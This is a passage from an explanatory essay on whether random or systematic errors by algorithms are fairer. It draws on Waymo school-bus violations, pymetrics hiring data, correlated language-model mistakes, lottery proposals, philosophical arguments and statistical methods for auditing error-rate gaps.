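Human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations since the start of the school year, 24 of them to Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports that one in 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin had committed a violation, while Waymo had 25 violations with just over 100 cars, or about one for every four cars. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi may be on the road for most of the day and a private car usually isn't. Violations per stopped bus encountered would be a better measure.

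The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. This is weak evidence that the fines changed anyone's driving, because most drivers rarely meet a stopped school bus, and more than 99% of the area's roughly 2.1 million vehicles received no violation at all. It is also weak evidence that human drivers learn from a fine and Waymo's fleet did not, because a fleet of more than 100 cars has far more opportunities to repeat a mistake than a single driver does.

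Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is right, the cars could still behave badly around school buses, which account for a tiny part of their driving. An average over millions of miles can hide a fault that appears only in one situation, just as an average over many patients can hide poor results for a small group.

The people at risk from this fault were nearly all children because children are the ones who get on and off school buses, not because the cars were worse at seeing them. According to the recall filing, the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. This is a different problem from that of the pedestrian detectors that missed children more often than adults. If testers had placed adult-sized and child-sized dummies beside a stopped school bus, the Waymo cars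 might have driven past both in the same way. Disabled children were among those at risk, since an incident on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route.

Waymo's one reported collision with a child in these months did not involve a school bus. On 23 January, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

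### One screening company, 156 employers

The school bus incidents involved different children each time, but hiring data can show whether one person keeps getting the same result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

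Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score at least 0.5. It turns down 41.8% of applications on average. A position attracts about 2,400 applications, so an employer is unlikely to look at those pymetrics hasn't recommended.

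Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black people is 0.90 of the rate for white people, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

But US guidelines apply the test to each job, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. In Bommasani and colleagues' example, a company that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend women and men at equal rates overall.

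Of the 1,746 positions, 772 could be tested separately for adverse impact on Black applicants because enough Black applicants had given their race. Of those 772, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to put down to chance. These 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, compared with 0.5% for white applicants. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions that showed adverse impact on Black women in particular.

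The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove such gaps before it uses a model. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process included this safeguard. Gaps may have appeared anyway because the people who later applied differed from those in pymetrics's test data. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race, so the true number of positions with adverse impact may well be higher.

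### Rejection from every position

Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. Only 522 people applied to ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, even if each decision is independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compare the results with an independence baseline. They ask how often, if an applicant applies to several positions, the same number of randomly chosen people would all fail if each applied to just one of them. For one applicant it is:

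baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here r₁ is the rejection rate for the first position, r₂ is the rate for the second, and so on up to rₖ, where k is the number of applications. The researchers average this over everyone who applied to k positions.

The paper plots the baseline in a chart but doesn't state its value at ten applications. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% at four applications and 0.02%, or 1 in 6,000, at ten. The real baseline is somewhat different because rejection rates vary between positions. The observed rate was significantly higher than the baseline for every number of applications.

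The models have a lot in common. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for up to 330 days. If two models give similar weights to those results, they will usually reach the same decision. A few of the models, 42 in all, served positions at more than one company. An applicant to two positions that share a model may expect separate assessments but will get the same score twice.

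Bommasani and colleagues ran a simulation to find out whether these people could have succeeded elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through its other models. This worked for 939 people and 495 models. All 939 received at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. For each person, they listed the models the person had actually faced, and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's list. Ten applications were enough to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1% if decisions were independent, but it took 25 with the real models.

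The figure of 25 is an average over everyone in the simulation. The person with recommendations from 52 of the 495 models would still have about a 6% chance of 25 rejections in a row if the models were drawn at random. A recommendation also only puts an application in front of a human recruiter.

### Repeated rejection or repeated error?

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so their study can show repeated rejection but not repeated error. Some of the 21 people may have been unsuitable for all ten positions, and others may have been excellent candidates for several.

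This also makes the independence baseline hard to interpret. Suppose half of all applicants suit most jobs and face a 20% chance of rejection each time, while the other half face a 64% chance. The average is 42%, close to pymetrics' rate. If four recruiters decided independently, 8.5% of people would be rejected by all four, well above the 3% baseline and not far below the 10% in the study. With ten applications, only 0.6% would be rejected every time, but a wider spread of suitability could produce rates close to both of the observed ones. Rejections can therefore cluster on the same people through a shared algorithm or through employers correctly recognising the same weaknesses.

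The researchers support their baseline with data from Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. About as many applicants got no callbacks as we would expect if the companies decided independently. Of the applicants with ten applications, 3.2% got no callbacks, compared with a baseline of 6.4%, and the differences across all numbers of applications were small enough to be due to chance. But Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing. If applicants hardly differ in quality, employers have little reason to keep rejecting the same ones, even if they all judge quality well. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the clustering at pymetrics comes from its shared methods and how much from real differences between people.

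A better test would measure how well people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere performed in jobs they got by other routes. The results may also not apply to software that reads CVs, which uses different information.

### Similar mistakes from different language models

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) suggested that using models from different companies might not be enough for employers to avoid a monoculture if the models share components such as training data. Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of 71 language models, two at a time, on a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%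 for random choices.

Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Switching to a rival's model may therefore add less variety in mistakes as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with real CVs. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Here too, repeated rejection isn't enough to establish error, because all the employers were filling the same job. If every model had ranked applicants perfectly, all 20 employers would have interviewed the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would have got no interview.

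The similarity of models' errors is also hard to measure because, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, all models tend to fail on hard questions. Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 70% of the time, so a baseline that assumes independent errors and ignores difficulty predicts that they will agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They will agree on about 70%, even if their errors are independent within each difficulty level.

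When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess similarity between language models shrank sharply, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss will look hard. The researchers demonstrated this with 40 models of one type that predict people's incomes. The models' errors looked unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but a correlation appeared once they added other types of model for comparison. The data on language models don't yet show whether the similarity comes from hard questions or shared blind spots.

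Forecasting has the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula above, the three together are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on a prediction website, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

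Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

### Credit and medicine

There seems to be no study of lending or medicine that follows the same people across institutions, as the hiring study does. The closest evidence is of faults that recur in many places. The health-cost algorithm showed the same racial pattern in its maker's much larger dataset as at the first hospital, and Google's mammography system initially flagged too many women at 12 London sites. In lending, one misleading credit file can affect applications to every lender that checks it. This evidence does not show how many people get a wrong decision from every lender or hospital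 they turn to.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how such a pattern could arise even if every lender trained its own model. Suppose one reliable borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual financial history, and five lenders train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group (0.999 to the power of 1,000). All five models may then reject its members, since nothing in the data shows that they repay. If each lender had its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets would lack the group would be 0.7%.

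Giving the five models different random starting values wouldn't solve this problem, because it adds no information about people missing from the data. The lenders need more records for that, and in this example a shared set of 5,000 would also reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

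## Whether a random error is fairer than a systematic one

If five lenders all reject the same reliable borrowers because the data they share include no one like those borrowers, many people would call it unfair. If each lender instead rejected a few reliable borrowers by chance, the same people might call it bad luck. Anyone defending this common view has to show that an error's being random removes a person's ground for complaint, and that its being repeated creates one. A random error that wrongs someone would be a counterexample, as would a systematic error that wrongs no one.

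Complaints about errors can be comparative or non-comparative, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A comparative complaint is that other people got better treatment without good reason. A non-comparative complaint is that someone got worse treatment than they were due, whatever happened to anyone else. A patient whose doctor never looks at the scan has a non-comparative complaint even if the doctor neglects every patient alike.

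### What is wrong with an arbitrary decision

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They write mainly about hiring and lending, and examine what "arbitrary" could mean.

Calling a decision "arbitrary" could mean that it is unpredictable. Applicants would like to know what an employer wants, but they have a right to know only in special cases, such as when the employer has advertised its criteria and they have relied on them. Their complaint is then about a broken promise. "Arbitrary" could also mean that no rule constrains the decision, but software always follows a rule.

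The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is "unreasonable", but whether a decision is unreasonable depends on whose interests it should serve. If a lender had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, a bad decision would breach that duty, and calling it arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman conclude that an arbitrary decision is one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A single mistake doesn't prove this, because even the best available tool makes some mistakes. The applicant has to show that the lender had good evidence that its tool was poor. Even then, the complaint assumes that the lender owes applicants a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. For example, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people left out.

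They also reject the complaint that a tool fails to treat like cases alike. They argue that two people are alike only for some purpose, such as making widgets. If a tool picks one of two equally good widget makers and rejects the other, it serves its purpose badly, and they have already dismissed that complaint.

Their argument has limits, some of which they state. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but not because it is irrational, since race sometimes does predict what an employer wants to know. Courts owe defendants accurate decisions. The argument also depends on the lender having no duty to act in the applicant's interests. A doctor does have that duty to a patient, so a hospital that knowingly uses a poor diagnostic tool wrongs its patients even if the tool's errors are random.

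The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* disagrees even about private companies. It argues that when a decision matters enough, respect for the people affected requires good reasons, and that being able to try another employer may do little to change this. Few of us would accept an employer who chose staff by the colour of their sneakers. That intuition is strong, but it doesn't show whether the employer has wronged the applicants or merely behaved absurdly.

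### Exclusion from many opportunities

Creel and Hellman think it matters morally whether the same arbitrary decision recurs across a whole sector. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in the training data all happened to be terrible employees, and a model learned to reject anyone who went there. If one employer uses the model, a good candidate from Williams misses out on one job. If every employer uses it, or uses a different model trained on the same data, the candidate may find no work.

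Being shut out of work or credit is a serious harm on many moral theories, including those that emphasise freedom, the development of a person's abilities or the avoidance of social hierarchy. The harm grows with the number and importance of the opportunities closed. A harm this large needs a justification, and an arbitrary tool has none because it doesn't even serve the employers. An accurate tool has some justification, but Creel and Hellman think it may not be enough.

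Creel and Hellman therefore want to keep the same error from recurring at every employer. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all of them except Alice. Each makes one mistake. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets shortlisted. They propose that employers keep both models and choose between them at random for each decision, a method known as a random classifier ensemble. With five employers, the chance that all of them pass over Juan falls from 100% to about 3% (one in 32). Alice now has the same 3% chance of being passed over by all five, and the employers make no more mistakes than before.

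One argument for random errors over systematic ones is that they are less likely to fall repeatedly on the same person. Unlike the common view, this argument does not treat each random error as more excusable.

### Whether a shared algorithm shuts out more people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not necessarily shut out more people. They imagine a market in which algorithms do all the hiring and each employer takes the best candidate still available. The runner-up for the first job then gets the second. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm.

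For example, if three candidates compete for two jobs, each has a one in three risk of ending up jobless, whether the two employers share an algorithm or use separate ones. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, two of which leave a given candidate jobless. Separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and 12 of them leave that candidate jobless.

The comparison can go either way for groups too. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, a group is certain to suffer when all employers use the same algorithm, while using different ones might give someone from each group a job. But separate algorithms can leave a whole group jobless even if none of them ranks it last, since a person can come second on every list without coming first on any. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when there is only one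 algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss Creel's later argument that reaching a human recruiter is an opportunity in itself. They compare this to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. They think getting shortlisted is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan respond to the worry that a shared algorithm could leave the same people jobless year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm responds to new experience and qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also keep leaving the same people jobless. Suppose two employers have one job each, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B doesn't get a job, and still doesn't if both employers reverse their rankings the next year.

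Hedden and Raghavan's reply works well against the claim that sharing an algorithm raises the number of people excluded from a fixed set of jobs. It does less to address whether the right people are excluded. It also doesn't apply to decisions where one person's gain is not another's loss. If five clinics use the same model, all five may miss the same patient's tumour, and no other patient gets a diagnosis in exchange. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

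They find that agency, meaning people's power to improve their own prospects, can be a reason for either separate algorithms or a single one. With separate algorithms, a rejected applicant can learn from the experience and do better at the next employer, which they can't do if the first score follows them everywhere. But separate algorithms also reward people who can afford to send more applications. A single algorithm gives everyone one target to game, but with many algorithms, an applicant may do well by gaming just one.

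The objection they take most seriously is that several equally good algorithms together provide more information than any one of them. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, employers with separate, imperfect estimates hired better people than employers who shared one equally imperfect estimate. Separate algorithms also explore more. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing that person, so no one discovers the mistake, while a separate platform might still show the candidate to other recruiters.

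However, a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did even better in the hiring simulation. Building one may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every employer's information. The algorithm would also make fewer mistakes, but because it would give every employer the same answer, they would all still misjudge the same people.

### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

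Drawing lots is a more direct way to stop the same people from always losing. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires giving a good to a particular person. If two patients have an equal need for the same kidney, they have equal claims to it. Giving it to one of them without a lottery gives the other's claim no weight, while a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Broome thinks a slightly weaker claim should get a slightly smaller chance, so he favours lotteries weighted by the strength of people's claims.

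Hedden and Raghavan point out that Broome gives no argument for this last step, and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if chances should match merit, certainty can come closer to that ideal than a coin toss. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, for example, then 100% and 0% is closer than 50% each.

Brad Hooker raises a harder objection to Broome. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 1% chance, a weighted lottery will occasionally give it to the second, which seems very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

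Imagine a job centre with 20 training places and 50 applicants. It wants to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, and its model estimates that risk for each applicant.

| Applicants | Estimated risk | Places by strict ranking | Average places by partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 62% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 58% | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

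If the estimates are right, the strict ranking reaches an average of 15.2 people who need the training, compared with 15.0 for the partial lottery and 10 for an equal lottery among all 50. If the same people applied in three rounds with unchanged scores, the strict ranking would turn down the ten people at 58% every time. With the partial lottery, only two or three of the 20 people near the cut-off would miss out in all three rounds. The partial lottery's average loss of 0.2 people may not be real, because a model's estimates are rarely precise enough to distinguish a 62% risk from a 58% risk with confidence.

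Jain and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss records of people who had received no unemployment assistance. They selected a quarter of the people, giving half the places to those with the highest predicted risk and filling the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. Under strict ranking, about 63% of the people selected had stayed unemployed for at least a year. The lottery lowered this share by about 0.8 percentage points.

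They also tried drawing lots where models disagreed. They trained 11 models on different samples, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and held a weighted lottery for the remaining places. With random forests, this put 32% of the places into the lottery, with a loss of only 0.2 points. A lottery near the cut-off with the same number of places and people led to a loss of 0.6 points.

Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, but Jain and colleagues don't regard this inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery. A recruiter who is inconsistent because of tiredness or prejudice doesn't give applicants chances that match their claims to the job.

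### When drawing lots is unacceptable

Lotteries share out something scarce, and a correct diagnosis isn't scarce, because a doctor who tells one patient about a tumour can still tell the next. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice for a similar reason: a court has to judge each defendant on the evidence, not against other defendants. A lottery may still be fair for a scarce treatment, and some hospitals used one for COVID-19 drugs.

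In diagnosis, drawing lots also wastes information. Suppose two models read scans of the same 100 tumours, and each misses ten, including four that both miss. If the hospital picks a model at random for each scan, it will still miss ten tumours on average. But the models disagree about 12 of the scans. If a doctor examined those 12 and got them all right, the hospital would miss only four tumours.

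*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 US adults on what should happen when two equally good models disagree. Each person considered one of eight tasks, ranging from airline upgrades to detecting tumours. Choosing the outcome at random was the least popular option overall, and leaving it to a human expert was the most popular. People also disliked using the first model's answer, which is what developers usually do.

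The survey measures opinion, which doesn't settle what is fair. It also described the models as good because they usually agreed with human experts, and this wording may have favoured the expert. In a field where experts are less accurate than the models, leaving the decision to the experts could cause more errors.

### Errors that carry an earlier injustice forward

Some errors seem worse because they add to an earlier injustice. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) argues that we have a reason not to compound an injustice someone has already suffered. In one of its examples, a woman is more likely to die in the coming year because she is a victim of domestic abuse. A life insurer that charges her more for this reason may be pricing the risk accurately, but it makes the abuse cost her money as well.

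On Hellman's account, an insurer or employer compounds an injustice if it bases a decision on that injustice, or on its immediate effects, and the decision deepens the harm. An employer does this if it rejects an applicant for lacking skills that an unjustly underfunded school never taught. That is a reason against rejecting the applicant, but other reasons can outweigh it, so the employer may still be justified in hiring someone else.

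Injustice can make data inaccurate, as when sexist managers give good employees poor reviews. Hellman expects that if developers removed this kind of error, the remaining errors would be spread more randomly across the population. But injustice can also create real differences that are recorded correctly, and more accurate data won't remove those. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) uses the health-cost algorithm as an example of compounding. Unequal care had kept spending on Black patients low, and because spending was low, the algorithm gave them less help.

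In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that inequality has worse future effects when it follows race or sex than when it is equally large but follows no such pattern. Employers start to treat race as a sign of skill, so members of the disadvantaged group have less reason to invest in skills, and their lower investment seems to confirm the stereotype. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then concentrate the losses. This objection to patterned inequality would apply even if an employer could see the future and always picked the best candidates.

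The two views differ on the case of someone made poor by a wrong that follows no social pattern, such as theft by a business partner. Hellman's principle gives a lender some reason not to hold that poverty against the victim, while Eidelson's argument about patterns does not.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, ask whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. They find that predictions from historical crime data fail this test, while camera footage of an offence in progress passes. They consider it more troubling to punish people based on evidence that fails.

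### A careful decision for each person

Suppose a clinic misses 10% of tumours in every group of patients because it never checks its scanner. The misses are random, and every patient with a tumour has the same chance of being missed. The patients still have grounds to complain, because the clinic owed each of them reasonable care.

Still, the clinic did not owe each patient a correct answer, because every tool makes mistakes. A patient whose tumour is missed despite a good scanner and proper checks has been unlucky rather than neglected. The clinic is at fault if it could have prevented the error at a reasonable cost. If a second reading would have caught half the missed tumours at little cost, the clinic cannot justify skipping it by saying that the misses were random.

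This complaint also explains what is wrong with equalising error rates by making the better-served group's results worse. Neither group could then complain that its error rate was higher than the other's, but the patients whose results got worse would have a new complaint, and nobody in the other group would be better off.

### Two cases that test the common view

In the *uneven* system described earlier, each miss is random but three times as likely in group B as in group A. Broome's reasoning implies that this is unfair to group B even though the misses are random, because equally sick people have equal claims to a diagnosis, and equal claims call for equal chances of getting one.

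The strength of group B's complaint depends partly on what causes the errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss for others. By this standard, noisy credit scores for people with thin files are unfair if lenders could obtain better information at a reasonable cost. If past discrimination left the files thin, lenders have a further reason, on Hellman's argument, to look for that information, even though the errors are random for each borrower.

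The *fixed* system misses the same 100 people in each group every time, even if they share no recognised characteristic. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues argue that we can't demand equal error rates for every conceivable group, since any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group of people it gets wrong. Creel and Hellman agree that a single mistake about such a group is not unfair, but they object when a system keeps getting even one person wrong.

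The 100 people have a strong complaint if the disease is serious, because a second test won't help them. Repetition matters when it cuts a person off from something important. A film service that always recommends westerns to someone who hates them also repeats its error, but it hardly wrongs them.

One advantage of a systematic error over a random one is that someone may be able to find its cause. If the clinic discovers that the 100 people have dense tissue, it can examine them and similar patients another way. Nobody can predict whom the even system will miss. But once the clinic knows about the pattern, it can no longer attribute further misses of this kind to bad luck.

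## How an audit tells a real gap from chance

A clinic that compares its miss rates for two groups will nearly always find a difference, because chance alone is usually enough to make the rates differ. An auditor has to work out whether the difference is larger than chance would explain and, if so, what kind of error caused it.

### Choosing the error and testing the gap

The auditor starts by deciding which error and which groups to compare, ideally before seeing any results. Which error matters most depends on what happens to people afterwards. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives hospital examples. If a score decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, the miss rate matters most, because a missed patient goes home without help. For sepsis alarms, the paper recommends comparing miss rates at a fixed alarm rate. If a score predicts death, a false positive can also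 do serious harm, since it may lead doctors to discuss the aims of treatment with the family too early.

Suppose a scan reader misses 40 of 400 ill patients in group A (10%) and 52 of 400 in group B (13%). The two-proportion test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ill patients, and p is the miss rate for both groups together (11.5%). The result is 0.03 / 0.0226, or about 1.33. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 18% of audits. This percentage is the p-value, and auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to 7.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible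 with no gap and with one more than twice as large as the auditor observed.

An audit's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With 400 ill patients per group, a true gap between 10% and 13% would reach significance in only about a quarter of audits. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about this many ill patients:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

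The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Healthy people don't count towards a miss rate, so the auditor may have to test far more people than the formula gives.

| True miss rates | Ill patients needed per group | People to test per group if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 3,920 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 13,660 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 | 35,400 |
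| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 295,000 |

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no gap for at least three reasons: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. An auditor can make such a result more informative by stating the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect. With 400 ill patients per group and a 10% miss rate in one group, that is about 7 percentage points.

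A permutation test serves the same purpose as the two-proportion test. The auditor shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give a gap at least as large as the real one. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,000 invented patient records, with the risk of readmission deliberately set to differ by sex. One model's detection rates for women and men were 25.6 percentage points apart, with a p-value of 0.008. Another's were 5.5 points apart, with a p-value of 0.57. They conclude that the audit distinguishes systematic discrimination from random variation. But 1,000 records are too few to distinguish a 5.5-point gap from chance, so the second result doesn't show that chance caused it.

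### Many groups and very large samples

If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and none has a real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses more real gaps.

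The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on. The auditor then flags the last subgroup whose p-value is within its limit, and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.02 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would flag five subgroups without a correction, one with Bonferroni, and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the flags will be false on average.

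The correction can't fix a test whose p-values are wrong. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined four tests with Benjamini–Hochberg on simulated data, with 1,000 people split into 26 groups of about 38. Two of the tests still produced far too many false flags.

In very large samples, though, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. If a detector misses 20.0% of 100,000 people in one group and 20.6% of 100,000 in another, the p-value is below 0.001 for a gap of only 0.6 percentage points. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* reports a human example from more than 30,000 hospital visits. The difference in waiting times between women and men was statistically significant but too small to plausibly affect anyone's care.

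Auditors therefore also report an effect size, which doesn't grow with the sample. In their study of nearly 195,000 pedestrians, Khoshkdahan and colleagues used Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₂) − 2 × arcsin(√p₁)

The angles are in radians. By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The gap between 20.0% and 20.6% has an h of about 0.015. But these labels don't measure how much harm a gap causes. For miss rates of 10% and 13%, h is only 0.09, yet that gap means 300 more missed diagnoses for every 10,000 ill people in the second group. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable and then test whether the real gap exceeds it, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* does.

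### Finding the kind of error

Once a gap looks real, the auditor can run the same cases through the system again. This shows whether the errors are systematic and fall on the same people, or fall on different people each time, as in the *uneven* system described earlier.

To retrain the model, an auditor needs access to the training data and code. The auditor can then resample the data, retrain as Cooper and colleagues did, and measure the gap in each copy. If the gap varies widely or changes direction, much of the deployed model's gap may be due to chance in training. If nearly every copy has a similar gap, another training run won't remove it. The cause may be bias, noise, or variance that is consistently higher for one group.

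For numerical predictions, the auditor can compare both the average error and the spread of errors. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives the example of a program that grades essays. A program biased against non-native speakers consistently marks them down, while one whose errors only vary more for them grades some accurately and others arbitrarily. To check whether errors change with age, the method orders people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each error is above or below the average. If the total strays further from zero than chance would explain, the errors change with age. The auditor doesn't have to choose age bands in advance. But to find out whether the program gives the same essay the same wrong grade every time, the auditor would have to run it again.

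Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, compare the whole distribution of errors, including how lopsided it is and how many extreme errors it contains. They applied this method to COVID-19 forecasts for US counties and found differences linked to race.

Breaking results down by site and condition can uncover a fault that the average hides. Suppose 20 hospitals each test 100 ill patients from group A and 100 from group B. The system misses 10% of both groups at 19 of the hospitals. The other hospital scans its group B patients on a badly adjusted machine, and the system misses 40% of them but only 10% of group A. Across all the hospitals, the miss rates are 10% for group A and 11.5% for group B, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). At the hospital with the faulty machine, the p-value is about one in a million, well below the significance threshold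 even after correcting for 20 tests. In the hiring data from pymetrics, the overall selection rates also hid adverse impact at particular positions.

In breast screening, for example, a breakdown by site might also show that a gap comes from the scanners at the hospitals where most of group B is screened. The remedy would then be better scanners rather than a different model.

All these steps rely on the recorded outcomes being correct, so the auditor also has to check a sample of them against an independent measure, such as biopsies. Tools that look for the cause of a gap can also fail without warning. In simulations, a diagnostic that Roy and colleagues built to detect stand-ins for group membership classified all 144 test cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of possible stand-ins, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault.

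### Two audits of one police system

Essex Police has used live facial recognition software from Corsight since August 2024 and commissioned two studies of it. In one, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. In the other, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers ran the software on 2022 footage of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past police cameras ten times.

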